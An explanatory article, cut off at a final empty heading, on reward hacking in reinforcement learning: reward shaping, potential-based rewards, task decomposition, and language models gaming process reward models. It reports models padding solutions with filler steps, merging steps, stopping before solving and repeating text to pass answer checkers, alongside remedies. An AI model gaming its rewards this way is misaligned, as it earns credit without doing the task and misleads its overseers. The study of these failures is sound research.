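# Reward hacking of intermediate feedback and of automatic task decomposition

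## What are intermediate rewards and task decomposition, and what does it mean to game them?

Reinforcement learning trains a system by giving its actions a numerical score, called the reward, and adjusting the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. Engineers have used this method to train programs that play games, robots that grasp objects and, more recently, language models that solve mathematical problems and write software. In many of these tasks, the score that designers trust most comes at the end, when the game is won or lost or the software passes or fails its tests. Learning from such a late score is slow, so designers add rewards along the way, or break the task into smaller ones and reward those. Both methods help, but they also give the system new ways to collect reward without completing the task.

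### Policies, rewards and returns

The agent is the system that learns, and its environment is whatever it acts on. At each step the agent takes an action, and the environment moves from its current state to a new one and returns a reward, which is often zero. The agent chooses its actions using a policy, which is usually a neural network whose parameters are adjusted during training. An episode is one run from start to finish.

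Take a robot that has to carry a parcel across an office building. Its designers give it a reward of 1 on arrival and nothing before. Training tries to maximise the return, which is the total reward of the episode with later rewards multiplied by a discount factor γ, once for each step of delay:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example with a discount factor of γ = 0.99. A reward of 1 is worth 0.99¹⁵ = 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17, so discounting favours the shorter route even though the reward has no explicit term for speed. With γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts, so the robot would gain nothing by setting out.

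The return is different from the true objective, which is what the designers want to achieve. Here, they want the parcel to reach the right desk undamaged. A robot that arrives and drops the parcel down the stairwell earns the same return as one that delivers it properly, because the reward only approximates the true objective.

### Why a reward at the end teaches so little

An outcome reward depends only on the final result. Suppose a task consists of 20 choices between two options and gives a reward only if all 20 are right. An agent that chooses at random succeeds on average once in 2²⁰ tries, or about once in a million. Until it first succeeds, every episode returns zero reward, so the agent has no reason to prefer one sequence of choices to another.

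Researchers use tasks of this kind to test how well an algorithm explores. In the chain described in *The Potential of the Return Distribution for Exploration in RL* (2018), one of two actions moves the agent a link forward, the other ends the episode, and only the last link gives a reward. The correct action varies at random from link to link, because otherwise a neural network would learn the pattern and suddenly solve the entire chain. In *Diverse Priors for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Weng and Li (2023) ran several algorithms on chains of 1 to 20 choices with a limit of 5,000 episodes. Within that limit, an agent that chooses at random has about a 0.5% chance of finding the reward of the longest chain even once.

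If every correct choice also earns a small reward, an agent with a memory can avoid repeating mistakes, so it reaches the end of the chain after at most 20 failed episodes. This is why intermediate rewards, meaning any rewards that come before the end of a task, are attractive.

Few real tasks are as featureless as a random chain, and a language model trained on a lot of mathematics starts well above chance. Even so, *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey that maps the classical theory onto language models, notes that the probability of sampling a correct solution falls exponentially with the length of the reasoning. A single reward at the end also does not show which of the many actions led to success, which is known as the credit assignment problem.

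Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) describes the shortage in terms of information. A pass-or-fail reward conveys at most one bit per episode, and reaches that maximum only when the model succeeds half the time. A long reasoning episode can exceed 10,000 tokens (words or word fragments), and the essay's guess for the longer agent tasks of 2025 is a million. The essay presents scores for partial success as an obvious remedy, but says a model probably could not extract more than a few useful bits from them.

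### How this works for language models

A language model writes one token at a time. Yang and colleagues treat the prompt plus the text so far as the state, the next token as the action, the model as the policy, and one complete answer as the episode. Nearly all training frameworks set the discount factor to 1, so under an outcome reward a correct answer gets the same reward regardless of its length. The reward can come from a separate model trained on human or machine judgments, a fixed rule such as a comparison with the known answer, or another language model acting as judge.

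One of the two dominant training methods is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each question the model writes a group of answers, and a scorer gives each answer a reward rᵢ. The algorithm then compares each reward with those of the other answers to the same question:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

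The result is the answer's advantage. Updating the parameters makes the tokens of answers with a positive advantage more likely and those of answers with a negative advantage less likely. To keep the update small, the training objective limits the incentive to change any probability too far at once and penalizes the model for drifting away from a reference copy of itself.

If 4 of 16 answers are correct, and correct answers get a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct answer then gets an advantage of roughly +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) used groups of 16 and rewarded its first model, R1-Zero, only for a correct final answer and a prescribed format. R1-Zero's accuracy on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

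So outcome rewards can work very well if the starting model sometimes succeeds. If all 16 answers in a group are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the group provides no training signal about correctness. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) therefore keeps only groups with at least one correct and one incorrect answer. On a task that the model solves once in a million tries, this filter would discard almost every group.

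GRPO also has a version that rewards individual steps, using a process reward model (PRM) trained to score each step of a written solution. The algorithm normalises the scores across the group, and each token receives the sum of the normalised scores of the steps that end at or after it. In the experiments in *DeepSeekMath*, this version did better than the one that scored whole answers.

### Paying for parts, and dividing the whole

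Reward shaping means adding intermediate rewards to make a task easier to learn. A programmer can do this by hand. The search agent in *InfoFlow* (2025) answers complex questions, which its designers split into subgoals, such as finding a key person or checking a fact. The subgoals of each question have weights that add up to 1. The agent's reward is 1 for a correct final answer plus 0.3 times the total weight of the subgoals it resolves. An agent that answers wrongly therefore gets at most 0.3, even if it resolves every subgoal, and one that answers correctly gets at least 1.

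A process reward model (PRM) scores intermediate steps when nobody can write down a rule for scoring them. Some PRMs learn from thousands of solutions that people have marked step by step. Others learn from automatic labels. To label a step, a program has a model continue the solution from that step many times and counts how often it reaches the right answer.

The other remedy is task decomposition, which divides a task into steps, subgoals or subtasks. In hierarchical reinforcement learning, an upper level, the manager, sets subgoals or picks skills, and a lower level, the worker, carries them out. A learned skill with its own policy and stopping rule is called an option. Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025) explain in *Discovering Temporal Structure*, an overview of the field, that decomposition can help an agent explore further because subgoals are easier to reach than the whole task.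 It can also make credit assignment easier, because the agent can judge a handful of large decisions instead of thousands of small ones.

The division of a task may come from a human expert, the agent's own experience, recorded data or a language model. Language models now often divide their own work. The agent in *HIPIF* (2026) proposes its own subgoals as it works. In other systems, one model, called the orchestrator, divides a task and assigns the parts to other model instances, called subagents.

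Intermediate rewards and task decomposition are usually used together, because a subgoal without a reward is easy to miss. *Zero-Incentive Dynamics* (2025) tested methods built to find and use subgoals on tasks that gave no reward for reaching them. The methods failed to identify the subgoals and performed as poorly as general-purpose algorithms.

### Reward hacking and its three targets

Reward hacking means obtaining high reward in a way that does not serve the true objective. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of an imaginary cleaning robot. If the robot earns reward for not seeing any messes, it may close its eyes, and if it earns reward for each mess it cleans up, it may make messes in order to clean them. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) similarly describes behaviour that meets the literal specification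 of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) describes reward hacking in tool-using language models as exploiting weaknesses in the evaluation process instead of accomplishing the task. A formal definition compares how the reward and the true objective rank different policies.

Reward hacking does not require intent, although the word "hacking" suggests it. Training makes sampled answers that score well more likely, including any that do so by using a shortcut.

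Intermediate rewards create more opportunities for reward hacking, because a policy can exploit each component added to the reward. Yang and colleagues therefore call shaping and hacking "fundamentally coupled". Shaping can also change which policy is best, unless the extra rewards take a particular mathematical form. *DeepSeek-R1* used no learned scorers for answers or steps in its reasoning tasks, because DeepSeek had seen policies hack such scorers in large training runs. Partly for the same reason, *HIPIF* penalises a step only when the environment's response, such as "Nothing happens", shows that the step was a mistake.

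When a task is split into parts that each earn a reward, three different things can go wrong. Suppose, for example, that a landlord hires a decorator to repaint a flat.

**The score given to a part** can be gamed. Suppose a landlord pays for each room based on a photograph, and the decorator paints only the wall that faces the camera. Dividing the job into rooms is fine, but a photograph is a poor test of whether a room is finished. Other examples are the robot that closes its eyes and a written step that a PRM rates highly although it contributes nothing.

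**The rule for what counts as a part.** The landlord now inspects everything in person, but pays by the item on a worksheet that the decorator fills in. The decorator splits "paint the bedroom" into "wash the left wall", "wash the right wall", "stir the paint" and thirty more entries. He does each one well, so inspecting any single item would reveal no fault, but the landlord pays several times over for one bedroom. The robot that makes its own messes is a similar case, because it also creates the units that its designers reward.

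When one level of a system sets subtasks and another does them, either level can game the rewards. Suppose a landlord hires a contractor, who gives jobs to a painter, and both earn a bonus for every job completed. The contractor soon assigns mostly trivial jobs, such as opening a tin of paint, which the painter will almost certainly complete. The painter can game the bonus too. Told to clear the living room, the painter moves the furniture into the kitchen, which is the next room on the list, and reports the job complete.

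Real cases often involve more than one of these, but it is useful to distinguish them because a remedy for one may do nothing for another. For example, a better camera would stop the decorator who paints a single wall, but it would not affect the length of the worksheet.

### What does not count as reward hacking

When an agent attempts the task, fails and receives a low reward, the reward is working correctly and the agent has not gamed it. Amodei and colleagues similarly distinguish a wrong objective, which would lead to bad behaviour even with perfect learning, from a correct objective that an agent pursues badly because its training data were poor or its model too weak. More training may fix the second problem but tends to make the first worse.

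An unexpected solution isn't necessarily reward hacking either. Krakovna and colleagues compare two examples. A simulated robot arm was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one and was rewarded for the height of the red block's underside, so it flipped the red block over. The Go program AlphaGo, in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol, played Move 37, which no expert had expected and which proved pivotal. AlphaGo's move served its designers' goal of winning the game, while flipping the block earned reward without stacking it. Krakovna and colleagues place such solutions on a spectrum and concede that they have no objective way to tell the good from the bad.

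Finally, a hierarchy can be useless without being gamed. Klissarov and colleagues point out that a division that suits the task badly can slow learning or rule out the best policy, as when a ready-made skill for opening doors cannot cope with a door that sticks. In such cases the reward falls along with task performance. Intermediate rewards call for similar caution, since *Zero-Incentive Dynamics* found that making rewards denser could lower the success rate. A drop in success after designers add such rewards is therefore weak evidence of hacking until someone checks what reward the agent was receiving. When a manager issues the same pointless subgoal in every episode and the reward stays low, the hierarchy has failed to learn. But if the reward rises while the task goes undone, it is coming from the subgoal itself.

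## When does a reward for partial progress change which behaviour is best?

In reinforcement learning, an agent's reward can keep rising while the task goes undone. This is an old problem, and the best-known examples are a simulated bicycle, a boat in a video game and a simulated robot arm. In all three, the designers rewarded something that normally accompanies success, and training produced an agent that got the reward without succeeding.

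### The bicycle, the boat and the Lego brick

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal but did not penalise it for driving away. The agent rode in circles, 20 to 50 metres in radius, around its starting point. It earned reward on the part of each circle where it approached the goal and lost none on the rest, so it could keep earning reward without reaching the goal.

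OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a similar result in CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. OpenAI wanted the boat to finish the race quickly, preferably ahead of the others, but the reward was the game's score, which players earn by hitting targets along the course. The agent steered into a lagoon and circled there, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. The boat repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but the agent still scored 20% more than human players on average.

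Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), whose *AI Finds A Way* collects surprising behaviour in learning systems, think the agent would probably not have circled if the targets had been elsewhere or the course had lacked a lagoon. They report the same pattern in a benchmark based on the strategy game StarCraft II. The benchmark's designers rewarded agents for damaging enemy units, including their shields. Some shields regenerate, so the agents left those units alive, let the shields recover and damaged them again. In a 2021 competition on the dungeon game NetHack, many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and killed monsters for points instead of working towards the end of the game.

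The flipped Lego brick came from a more elaborate reward. In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) wanted a simulated arm to pick up one brick and stack it on another within 150 steps. Agents rewarded only for stacking the bricks never learned the full task, so the researchers added rewards for intermediate stages. Each step earned 0.125 while the fingers were at the brick, 0.25 while the brick was at least 3 cm above the table, and 1 while the bricks were stacked.

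They ran into three failures while designing these rewards. In one, the program calculated the grasping reward from the wrong point on the brick, so the agent could earn the reward by flipping the brick over. In another, the arm learned a grip unsuitable for stacking. In the third, the agent held on to the brick and never stacked it, because letting go ended the grasping reward before the stacking reward began. A version that also rewarded moving gradually closer to the brick and then to the stacking position taught the whole task. The final policies stacked the bricks in 95.5% of 1,000 trials.

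### A checkpoint that pays on every arrival

Whether circling is the best policy depends on details such as reward sizes and distances. In a small example, a checkpoint gives a reward of 1 every time the agent arrives. The goal is four steps beyond the checkpoint, gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode. Stepping off the checkpoint and back takes two steps. The agent has just reached the checkpoint and collected its reward.

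If it loops forever, it earns 1 on the second step, the fourth, the sixth and so on. The first step's reward counts in full, so with a discount factor of γ looping is worth

γ + γ³ + γ⁵ + … = γ / (1 − γ²)

and going on to the goal is worth 10γ³. With γ = 0.95, looping is worth 0.95 / (1 − 0.9025) = 9.74 and going on is worth 10 × 0.95³ = 8.57, so looping wins. With γ = 0.9, it loses.

| Discount factor | Looping forever | Going on to the goal |
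|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 4.74 | 7.29 |
| 0.95 | 9.74 | 8.57 |
| 0.99 | 49.75 | 9.70 |

Looping becomes the better behaviour when the discount factor rises above about 0.94. It is also better below about 0.34, because the goal is then too far away to count for much. Designers often choose a discount factor close to 1 so that distant goals matter, but this also makes an endless series of small rewards worth more. The agent can gain from looping even without endless time. At 0.95, looping once and then going on is worth 0.95 + 0.9025 × 8.57 = 8.69, compared with 8.57 for going straight on.

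A larger reward at the goal can fix this, but how large it must be depends on the discount factor. It would have to exceed 11.4 at a discount factor of 0.95 and 51 at 0.99. With a discount factor of 1, the usual setting for language models, every extra loop adds 1 to the return, so the total stays finite only if the episode length is limited.

Rewarding the checkpoint only once removes the loop but can still change the best route. Suppose the checkpoint is one step off the path, beside a point four steps from the goal. With γ = 0.95, a detour to the checkpoint and back is worth 1 + 0.9025 × 8.57 = 8.74, against 8.57 for walking straight on. The agent still reaches the goal, but two steps later. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), which examines reward functions written by language models, draws the same distinction: a one-time milestone bonus can change which path scores best, but a bonus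 on every step is more serious because it favours long episodes.

### Extra rewards that leave the ranking unchanged

In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) worked out which extra rewards are safe in any environment. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and pays the agent for each move from a state s to the next state s′:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

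They prove that a policy is optimal with this extra reward if and only if it is optimal without it. The potential function can be any bounded function of the state that is zero at terminal states.

The proof takes a few lines. If an episode passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the shaping rewards add the following to the return:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

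The term γΦ(s₁) appears with a plus sign in the first bracket and a minus sign in the second, so it cancels. The same happens to γ²Φ(s₂) and to every later term, which is why mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. After T steps, only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) remains. If the episode goes on forever, the first of these terms shrinks to zero, because γ is below 1. If the episode ends in a terminal state, the term is zero because the potential there is zero. Either way,

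shaped return = original return − Φ(s₀)

The agent cannot influence its starting state, so every policy loses the same amount and the ranking of policies does not change. A nearly optimal policy therefore remains nearly optimal.

Suppose the checkpoint in the example has potential 1, every other state has potential 0, and F replaces the reward of 1 per arrival. With γ = 0.95, leaving the checkpoint gives a reward of −1 and arriving gives 0.95. One loop is worth −1 + 0.95 × 0.95 = −0.0975, so looping forever is worth −0.0975 / (1 − 0.9025) = −1. Continuing to the goal is worth −1 + 8.57 = 7.57, which is 8.57 more than looping. Without shaping, looping is worth 0 and continuing is worth 8.57, so the difference is the same.

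An agent that reaches the checkpoint for the first time still earns 0.95 as an early hint, but it loses that reward when it leaves. A potential of 100 would give −100 for looping and −91.43 for going on, so the gap would still be 8.57. The potential therefore does not have to be sensible for the best behaviour to stay the same. If Popov and colleagues had used the height of the wrong point on the brick as a potential, flipping the brick could not have become the best policy under the theorem's conditions, provided that the reward for stacking was correct.

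Klassen (2016), in lecture slides that share the title of Ng, Harada and Russell's paper, applies the idea to a toy version of the bicycle example. Each move has a reward of −1, there is no discounting, and each move towards the goal earns a bonus of 3. Moving forward and then back gives a total reward of 2 − 1 = 1, so the agent gains reward by going back and forth. If the bonus instead comes from a potential that rises by 3 with each state on the way to the goal, a move back loses an extra 3. The round trip then totals −2, the same as two moves without any bonus.

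The theorem has a converse. If an extra reward does not have the potential-based form, adding it makes a suboptimal policy look best in some environment. Loops show why in the case without discounting. If the extra rewards around a loop add up to more than zero, the agent can keep collecting reward by repeating the loop. If they add up to less than zero, they discourage a loop that the task may require. If they add up to zero around every loop, and the agent can get from any state to any other, then the total extra reward between two states is the same by every route, so it is a difference of potentials. Many bonuses without the potential-based form do no harm in a particular environment, but the designer has to know that environment to be sure.

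### Where the guarantee stops

Training programs usually cut episodes off after a fixed number of steps, wherever the agent is, so the term γᵀΦ(s_T) stays in the return. *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) notes that maximising the shaped return is then no longer the same as maximising the original, because the policy affects the last state. In the checkpoint example, with a potential of 20 at the checkpoint, γ = 0.95 and a limit of four steps, an agent that loops twice ends on the checkpoint with a return of −20 + 0.95⁴ × 20 = −3.71. An agent that goes to the goal gets −20 + 8.57 = −11.43. Looping again gives the higher return, though it would give the lower one without the limit.

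Marek Grześ's 2017 remedy is to count the potential of the last state as zero, whatever that state is. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) points out a drawback: in a task that rewards only reaching the goal, all episodes that miss the goal then have the same return, however close they came. The method in that paper therefore leaves the final potentials in place and gives up the guarantee that shaping preserves the best behaviour. The conflict is hard to avoid, because a return that ranks one failed episode above another already differs from the original ranking. The version of GRPO that scores whole answers would get nothing from a potential set to zero at the end, since a group of wrong answers would still all have the same reward.

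The cancellation also requires a state's potential to be the same when the agent enters and when it leaves. In *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Bahrpeyma (2026) points out that the classical guarantee covers fixed potentials, whereas in current systems the value estimates, novelty measures and human feedback behind a shaping reward change during training. Suppose a learned model rates the checkpoint at 1.2 when the agent arrives and at 1.0 when it leaves. Without discounting, the agent gains 0.2 in extra reward from each such visit. The guarantee does not cover arbitrary changes like this over time. One solution is to record the potential on arrival and use that number on departure, even if the model's rating has changed.

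It is easy to think that an added reward preserves the optimal policy when it doesn't. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes a method that Harutyunyan and colleagues published in 2015 for converting any reward into a potential-based one, with a potential that depends on the action and the time as well as the state. The conversion was meant to preserve the optimal policy, but in 2022 Behboudian and colleagues showed that it can alter it.

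The guarantee is also relative to the designer's original reward. Krakovna and colleagues describe the CoastRunners targets as a shaping reward that changed the best policy because it was not potential-based. In OpenAI's account, however, the game score was the reward itself. Turning the target points into potentials would have stopped the circling, but the boat would have learned to race only if OpenAI had also added a reward for finishing.

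Finally, the theorem concerns only which policy is best. It doesn't guarantee that learning will be faster, or that training will find that policy at all. The arm that kept hold of its brick is an example. In the version that rewarded only grasping and stacking, holding the brick up for all 150 steps earns at most 37.5, while policies that stack reliably earn more than 100. But an agent that is holding the brick has to give up some reward before it can discover that stacking earns more.

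*Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) cites Eric Wiewiora's result that adding potential-based shaping is equivalent to giving the learner different initial estimates. The potential therefore acts as a first guess, which the agent has to unlearn if it is bad. The ideal potential is the optimal value function, which gives the best return obtainable from each state. With that potential, the best action in any state has an expected shaped reward of zero and every worse action has a negative one, so the agent only needs to look one step ahead. If the only reward is 1 for success and there is no discounting, this amounts to rewarding changes in the chance of success under the best policy. Some scores for reasoning steps in language models are calculated as a similar difference.

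Of course, a designer who knew the optimal value function would not need to train anything, so in practice the potential is an estimate. Ng and colleagues tested this in a grid where each step costs 1 and a move succeeds 80% of the time. Their estimate of a state's value was minus the distance to the goal, divided by 0.8. In a harder version, the agent had to pick up four flags in order before going to the goal. With n flags collected, and t as an estimate of the steps needed to reach the goal directly from the start, the potential was

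Φ = −t × (5 − n − 0.5) / 5

Each flag thus raises the potential by t/5. This rewards subgoals without changing which policy is best, and it requires only a rough estimate of how long the task takes.

Faster learning is not assured on larger problems. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compared potential-based and ordinary shaping on a humanoid robot and found that the potential-based rewards had only a marginal benefit in learning speed but were much less sensitive to their scale. This fits the theorem, since multiplying a potential by ten does not change the best policy, while doing the same to an ordinary bonus may change it.

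### Subgoals that pay only once

A designer who knows the environment can use simpler rewards. Many tasks have one-way subgoals, which the agent can reach at most once per episode. For example, an agent that picks up a key keeps it for the rest of the game, and a tower it destroys stays destroyed. Zhai, Baek and colleagues (2022) proved in *Computational Benefits of Intermediate Rewards for Goal-Reaching Policy Learning* that rewarding such subgoals makes planning faster under certain conditions.

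Their proof uses value iteration, a planning method that starts with a value of zero for every state and then updates all states in repeated sweeps. Each sweep sets a state's value to the best available sum of the next reward and the discounted value of the next state. Information about a reward therefore spreads by one step per sweep. If the start is eight steps from the goal and only the goal gives a reward, it takes eight sweeps before the start has a positive value and the agent can choose the right direction. In one of their examples, two subgoals divide this route so that the longest stretch is three steps, and three sweeps are enough. The result assumes that actions have predictable effects, that all subgoals give the same reward, and that every route to the goal passes through all of them in the same order. Under these assumptions, the agent still takes the shortest path.

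If several routes lead to the goal, each through its own subgoals, the nearest subgoal must also be worth more than everything the agent could collect by heading elsewhere. It is sufficient that γ + γʰ is at most 1, where h is the smallest distance between subgoals, and that the reward for the goal is less than 1/(1 − γʰ) times the reward for a subgoal. With γ = 0.9, the subgoals would have to be at least 22 steps apart, and the goal's reward could be at most about 1.1 times a subgoal's. Few real tasks would meet these requirements, but Zhai and colleagues found that agents also succeeded under looser conditions in grid-world experiments. Even an agent that reaches the goal may miss the shortest path by moving from one nearby subgoal to the next. Unlike a potential, a one-way subgoal does not preserve the ranking of policies.

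Rewarding each subgoal only once limits the total reward available from a finite set of subgoals. After the agent has collected those rewards, only the goal's reward is left to earn. Zhai and colleagues show what happens without this limit, using a subgoal that gives a reward of 100 on every visit, next to a goal that gives 10, with a discount factor of 0.9. However many sweeps the planner makes, the resulting policy stays at the subgoal forever.

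They also trained agents on a small version of Pacman, in which the player wins by eating all the food pellets before a ghost catches it. The agent received a reward of 10 for winning and -10 for losing. Each pellet is a one-way subgoal because the player can eat it only once, whereas it could collect a reward for surviving at every step. The table shows the share of games won after different amounts of training.

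| Reward per pellet | Reward per step survived | After 500 episodes | After 1,000 | After 2,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.1% | 0.6% | 96.0% |
| 1 | 0 | 33.0% | 78.0% | 98.4% |
| 10 | 0 | 57.8% | 93.6% | 97.9% |
| 1 | 1 | 1.9% | 2.5% | 12.9% |

Rewarding the agent for eating pellets made learning much faster and barely changed its final win rate, but adding a reward for survival drastically lowered that rate. According to Zhai and colleagues, the agent concentrated on dodging the ghost instead of eating, and the ghost eventually caught it. Surviving ten steps earned as much reward as winning the game, so the agent had a clear incentive to dodge. However, we cannot tell from the win rates alone how much of the drop was due to slow learning.

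Rewarding the pellets was safe partly because the game fixed their number in advance. A language model that writes out its own solution also determines the number of steps, so it can get more reward by adding steps, even if each step is rewarded only once.

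## How can a model gain by changing how it cuts its work into steps?

A process reward model (PRM) scores each step based on the problem, the earlier steps and the step itself (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*). Some PRMs output a number, often between 0 and 1, while others write a short critique of each step and mark it correct or incorrect. The training program then combines these scores into a reward, and the rule it uses affects which way of cutting the work into steps earns the most reward.

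### From many scores to one reward

The simplest rule is addition. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, write the goal of step-level training as maximising the expected value of

R₁ + R₂ + … + R_K

where R_k is the score of step k and K is the number of steps, which depends on how the model lays out its text.

*TRACES* (2026) finds no agreed definition of a step in the literature. According to *PDCR* (2026), the most common method is to start a new step at each line break or at the end of each sentence. Some researchers first train the model to write markers such as "Step 1:", and others divide the text where the model's uncertainty changes. The model writes the line breaks, full stops and markers, so training can change where it puts them.

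Suppose a solution has five steps and a PRM gives each of them 0.5. The model could add ten filler steps that score 0.9 each, or merge the five steps into one that still scores 0.5.

| | Sum | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five steps | 2.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Five steps and ten filler steps | 11.5 | 0.77 | 0.50 |
| The same work as one step | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

If the reward is the sum of the step scores, any step with a positive score raises it, even a poor one. If the reward is the average, a new step helps if it scores above the current average. If the reward is the minimum, a new step can never help, and fewer, larger steps are favoured because each step is another chance for the PRM to give a low score by mistake. For example, if a PRM wrongly rejects one correct step in 20, and its errors are independent, it accepts every step of a correct solution 36% of the time when there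 are 20 steps, 77% when there are five and 95% when there is one.

### Filler under a sum

An early experiment showed that a model can heavily exploit a reward that adds up its step scores. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model, Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, on mathematics problems. A correct final answer earned a reward of 5. In some runs, the model also received the PRM's score, at most 1, for each step.

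The model learned to write many short steps that did not advance the solution. Asked for the tenth term of a sequence, it wrote "Understand pattern", "Find known numbers" and "Establish formula", which all scored above 0.95. Later steps, each just an emoji or a single word such as "nothing", scored between 0.12 and 0.20. The PRM rated these steps as probably wrong, but they still increased the total reward because it was the sum of the step scores. The whole response earned 146.42. At 0.12 each, about 40 such steps earn as much as a correct answer.

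Gao and colleagues proposed two repairs, which they named Clip and Delta. Clip subtracts a threshold η from each score and cuts off anything above zero:

r_k = min(p_k − η, 0)

Here p_k is the PRM's score for step k. With η = 0.7, each step that scores 0.5 gets a reward of −0.2 and each filler step that scores 0.9 gets 0, so the five-step solution in the table gets −1.0 with or without the filler. A solution's total reward from its steps can't exceed zero, however many steps it has.

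Delta pays the difference between the scores of neighbouring steps. For a solution with K steps:

- r_k = p_k − p_{k+1} for every step before the second-to-last
- r_k = p_k for the second-to-last step
- r_k = 0 for the last step, where the reward for a correct answer takes over

When the program adds up these step rewards, every term except p₁ cancels, as in potential-based shaping, so the total cannot exceed 1. The rewards from step k onwards add up to p_k, so later filler steps cannot raise the credit of earlier steps.

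The table shows the accuracy of the model on MATH, a set of competition problems, when it always writes its most probable next token.

| Training reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No further training | 24.90% |
| Correct answer only | 30.58% |
| Correct answer and summed PRM scores | 11.16% |
| Correct answer and Clip | 30.30% |
| Correct answer and Delta | 30.68% |
| Correct answer, Clip and Delta | 31.44% |

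The figure for summed scores comes from the first of five passes through the training data, because accuracy fell in later passes. Normalising the PRM scores, as *DeepSeekMath* did, only delayed this decline. Accuracy was 29.66% after two passes and 12.36% after five.

Clip and Delta prevented the collapse, but the model scored less than one percentage point higher with the PRM than with the reward for correct answers alone. The combination also produced small gains for most of the larger or more specialised models that Gao and colleagues tried. Qwen2-Math-7B-Instruct did slightly worse with it, scoring 76.00% against 76.42% with the reward for correct answers alone.

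Gao and colleagues tested averaging the step scores, which might seem a simpler repair, on artificial solutions. They made these by padding a finished solution with nonsense steps, copies of a middle step, or copies of the closing sentence that states the answer. With enough copies of the closing sentence, the padded version had a higher average than the original. A fixed penalty for each step failed in all three cases, because the filler steps scored more than the penalty subtracted.

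### Thinking without solving

In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) attribute much of the trouble with PRMs to adding up the step scores. When researchers use a PRM to pick the best of several finished solutions, they usually judge each solution by its lowest step score, since one wrong step can spoil the rest. In training, however, they add the scores up. Cheng and colleagues' method, PURE, uses the minimum in training too. Every step up to and including the lowest-scoring one gets that lowest score as its credit, and every later step gets zero.

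PURE approximates this rule by reweighting the n scores before adding them:

r*_i = r_i × exp(−r_i/T) / [exp(−r_1/T) + … + exp(−r_n/T)]

Steps with lower scores get larger weights, and a smaller T widens the gap. At T = 0.1, the value used in the main experiments, a step scored −0.5 has over a million times the weight of one scored 0.9, so practically only the lowest score counts.

In one of their training examples, the model only thinks about the problem for three steps, then tries to solve it in six more and makes several errors. Under a sum without discounting, each step's credit is its own score plus all later scores. The three thinking steps got 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82, while the six solution steps all got negative credit, down to −1.24. The model could have raised its total from 2.54 to 2.71 by stopping after the third step. This is the first hack in their catalogue, where the model discusses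 how to solve a problem but never solves it. Under PURE's rule, here with T = 1, all nine steps got negative credit, and the first wrong step got the most.

Cheng and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 8,000 problems, using a PRM trained on human labels. With the sum, training collapsed at training step 25, and by training step 80 average accuracy on five benchmarks was around 30%, below the untrained model's 39.5%. With the minimum, the best saved version reached 49.3%, compared with 48.3% for a model rewarded only for correct final answers. Adding known answers for a tenth of the problems raised the result to 53.3%. One benchmark, AMC23, accounts for 4.5 points of the resulting five-point lead over the model rewarded only for final answers, which scored 60.0% on it, compared with 82.5% for the mixture.

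Using the minimum didn't end the hacking either. In the runs that used only the PRM, the score for correct answers fell sharply at training step 270 while the PRM reward rose, because the model had started writing answers with almost no content.

In a third hack, the model learned to stop writing double line breaks, which the program used to mark the start of a new step. One response worked through a whole geometry problem in a single step and gave a length as √545 when the correct answer was 30. Cheng and colleagues traced this to the baseline, the typical reward that a training program subtracts so that only better-than-usual behaviour becomes more likely. Their program subtracted the average reward per step once for every step. If that average is 0.1, a five-step solution with a total reward of 0.5 is left with 0, while a one-step solution with the same total is left with 0.4. Computing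 the baseline per token instead removed the advantage of having few steps.

The collapse at training step 365 had a different cause. In a run on Qwen2.5-7B that combined known answers with doubled PRM rewards, the answer checker passed some long, highly repetitive responses because they happened to end in the right answer. The first appeared at step 361, and rewards and accuracy fell sharply four steps later. Treating such responses as wrong did little good, because the repetition detector caught only identical text and the model learned to repeat itself in near-synonyms. The PRM also missed this kind of repetition, because its training data had no examples of it.

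### Splitting, merging and appending

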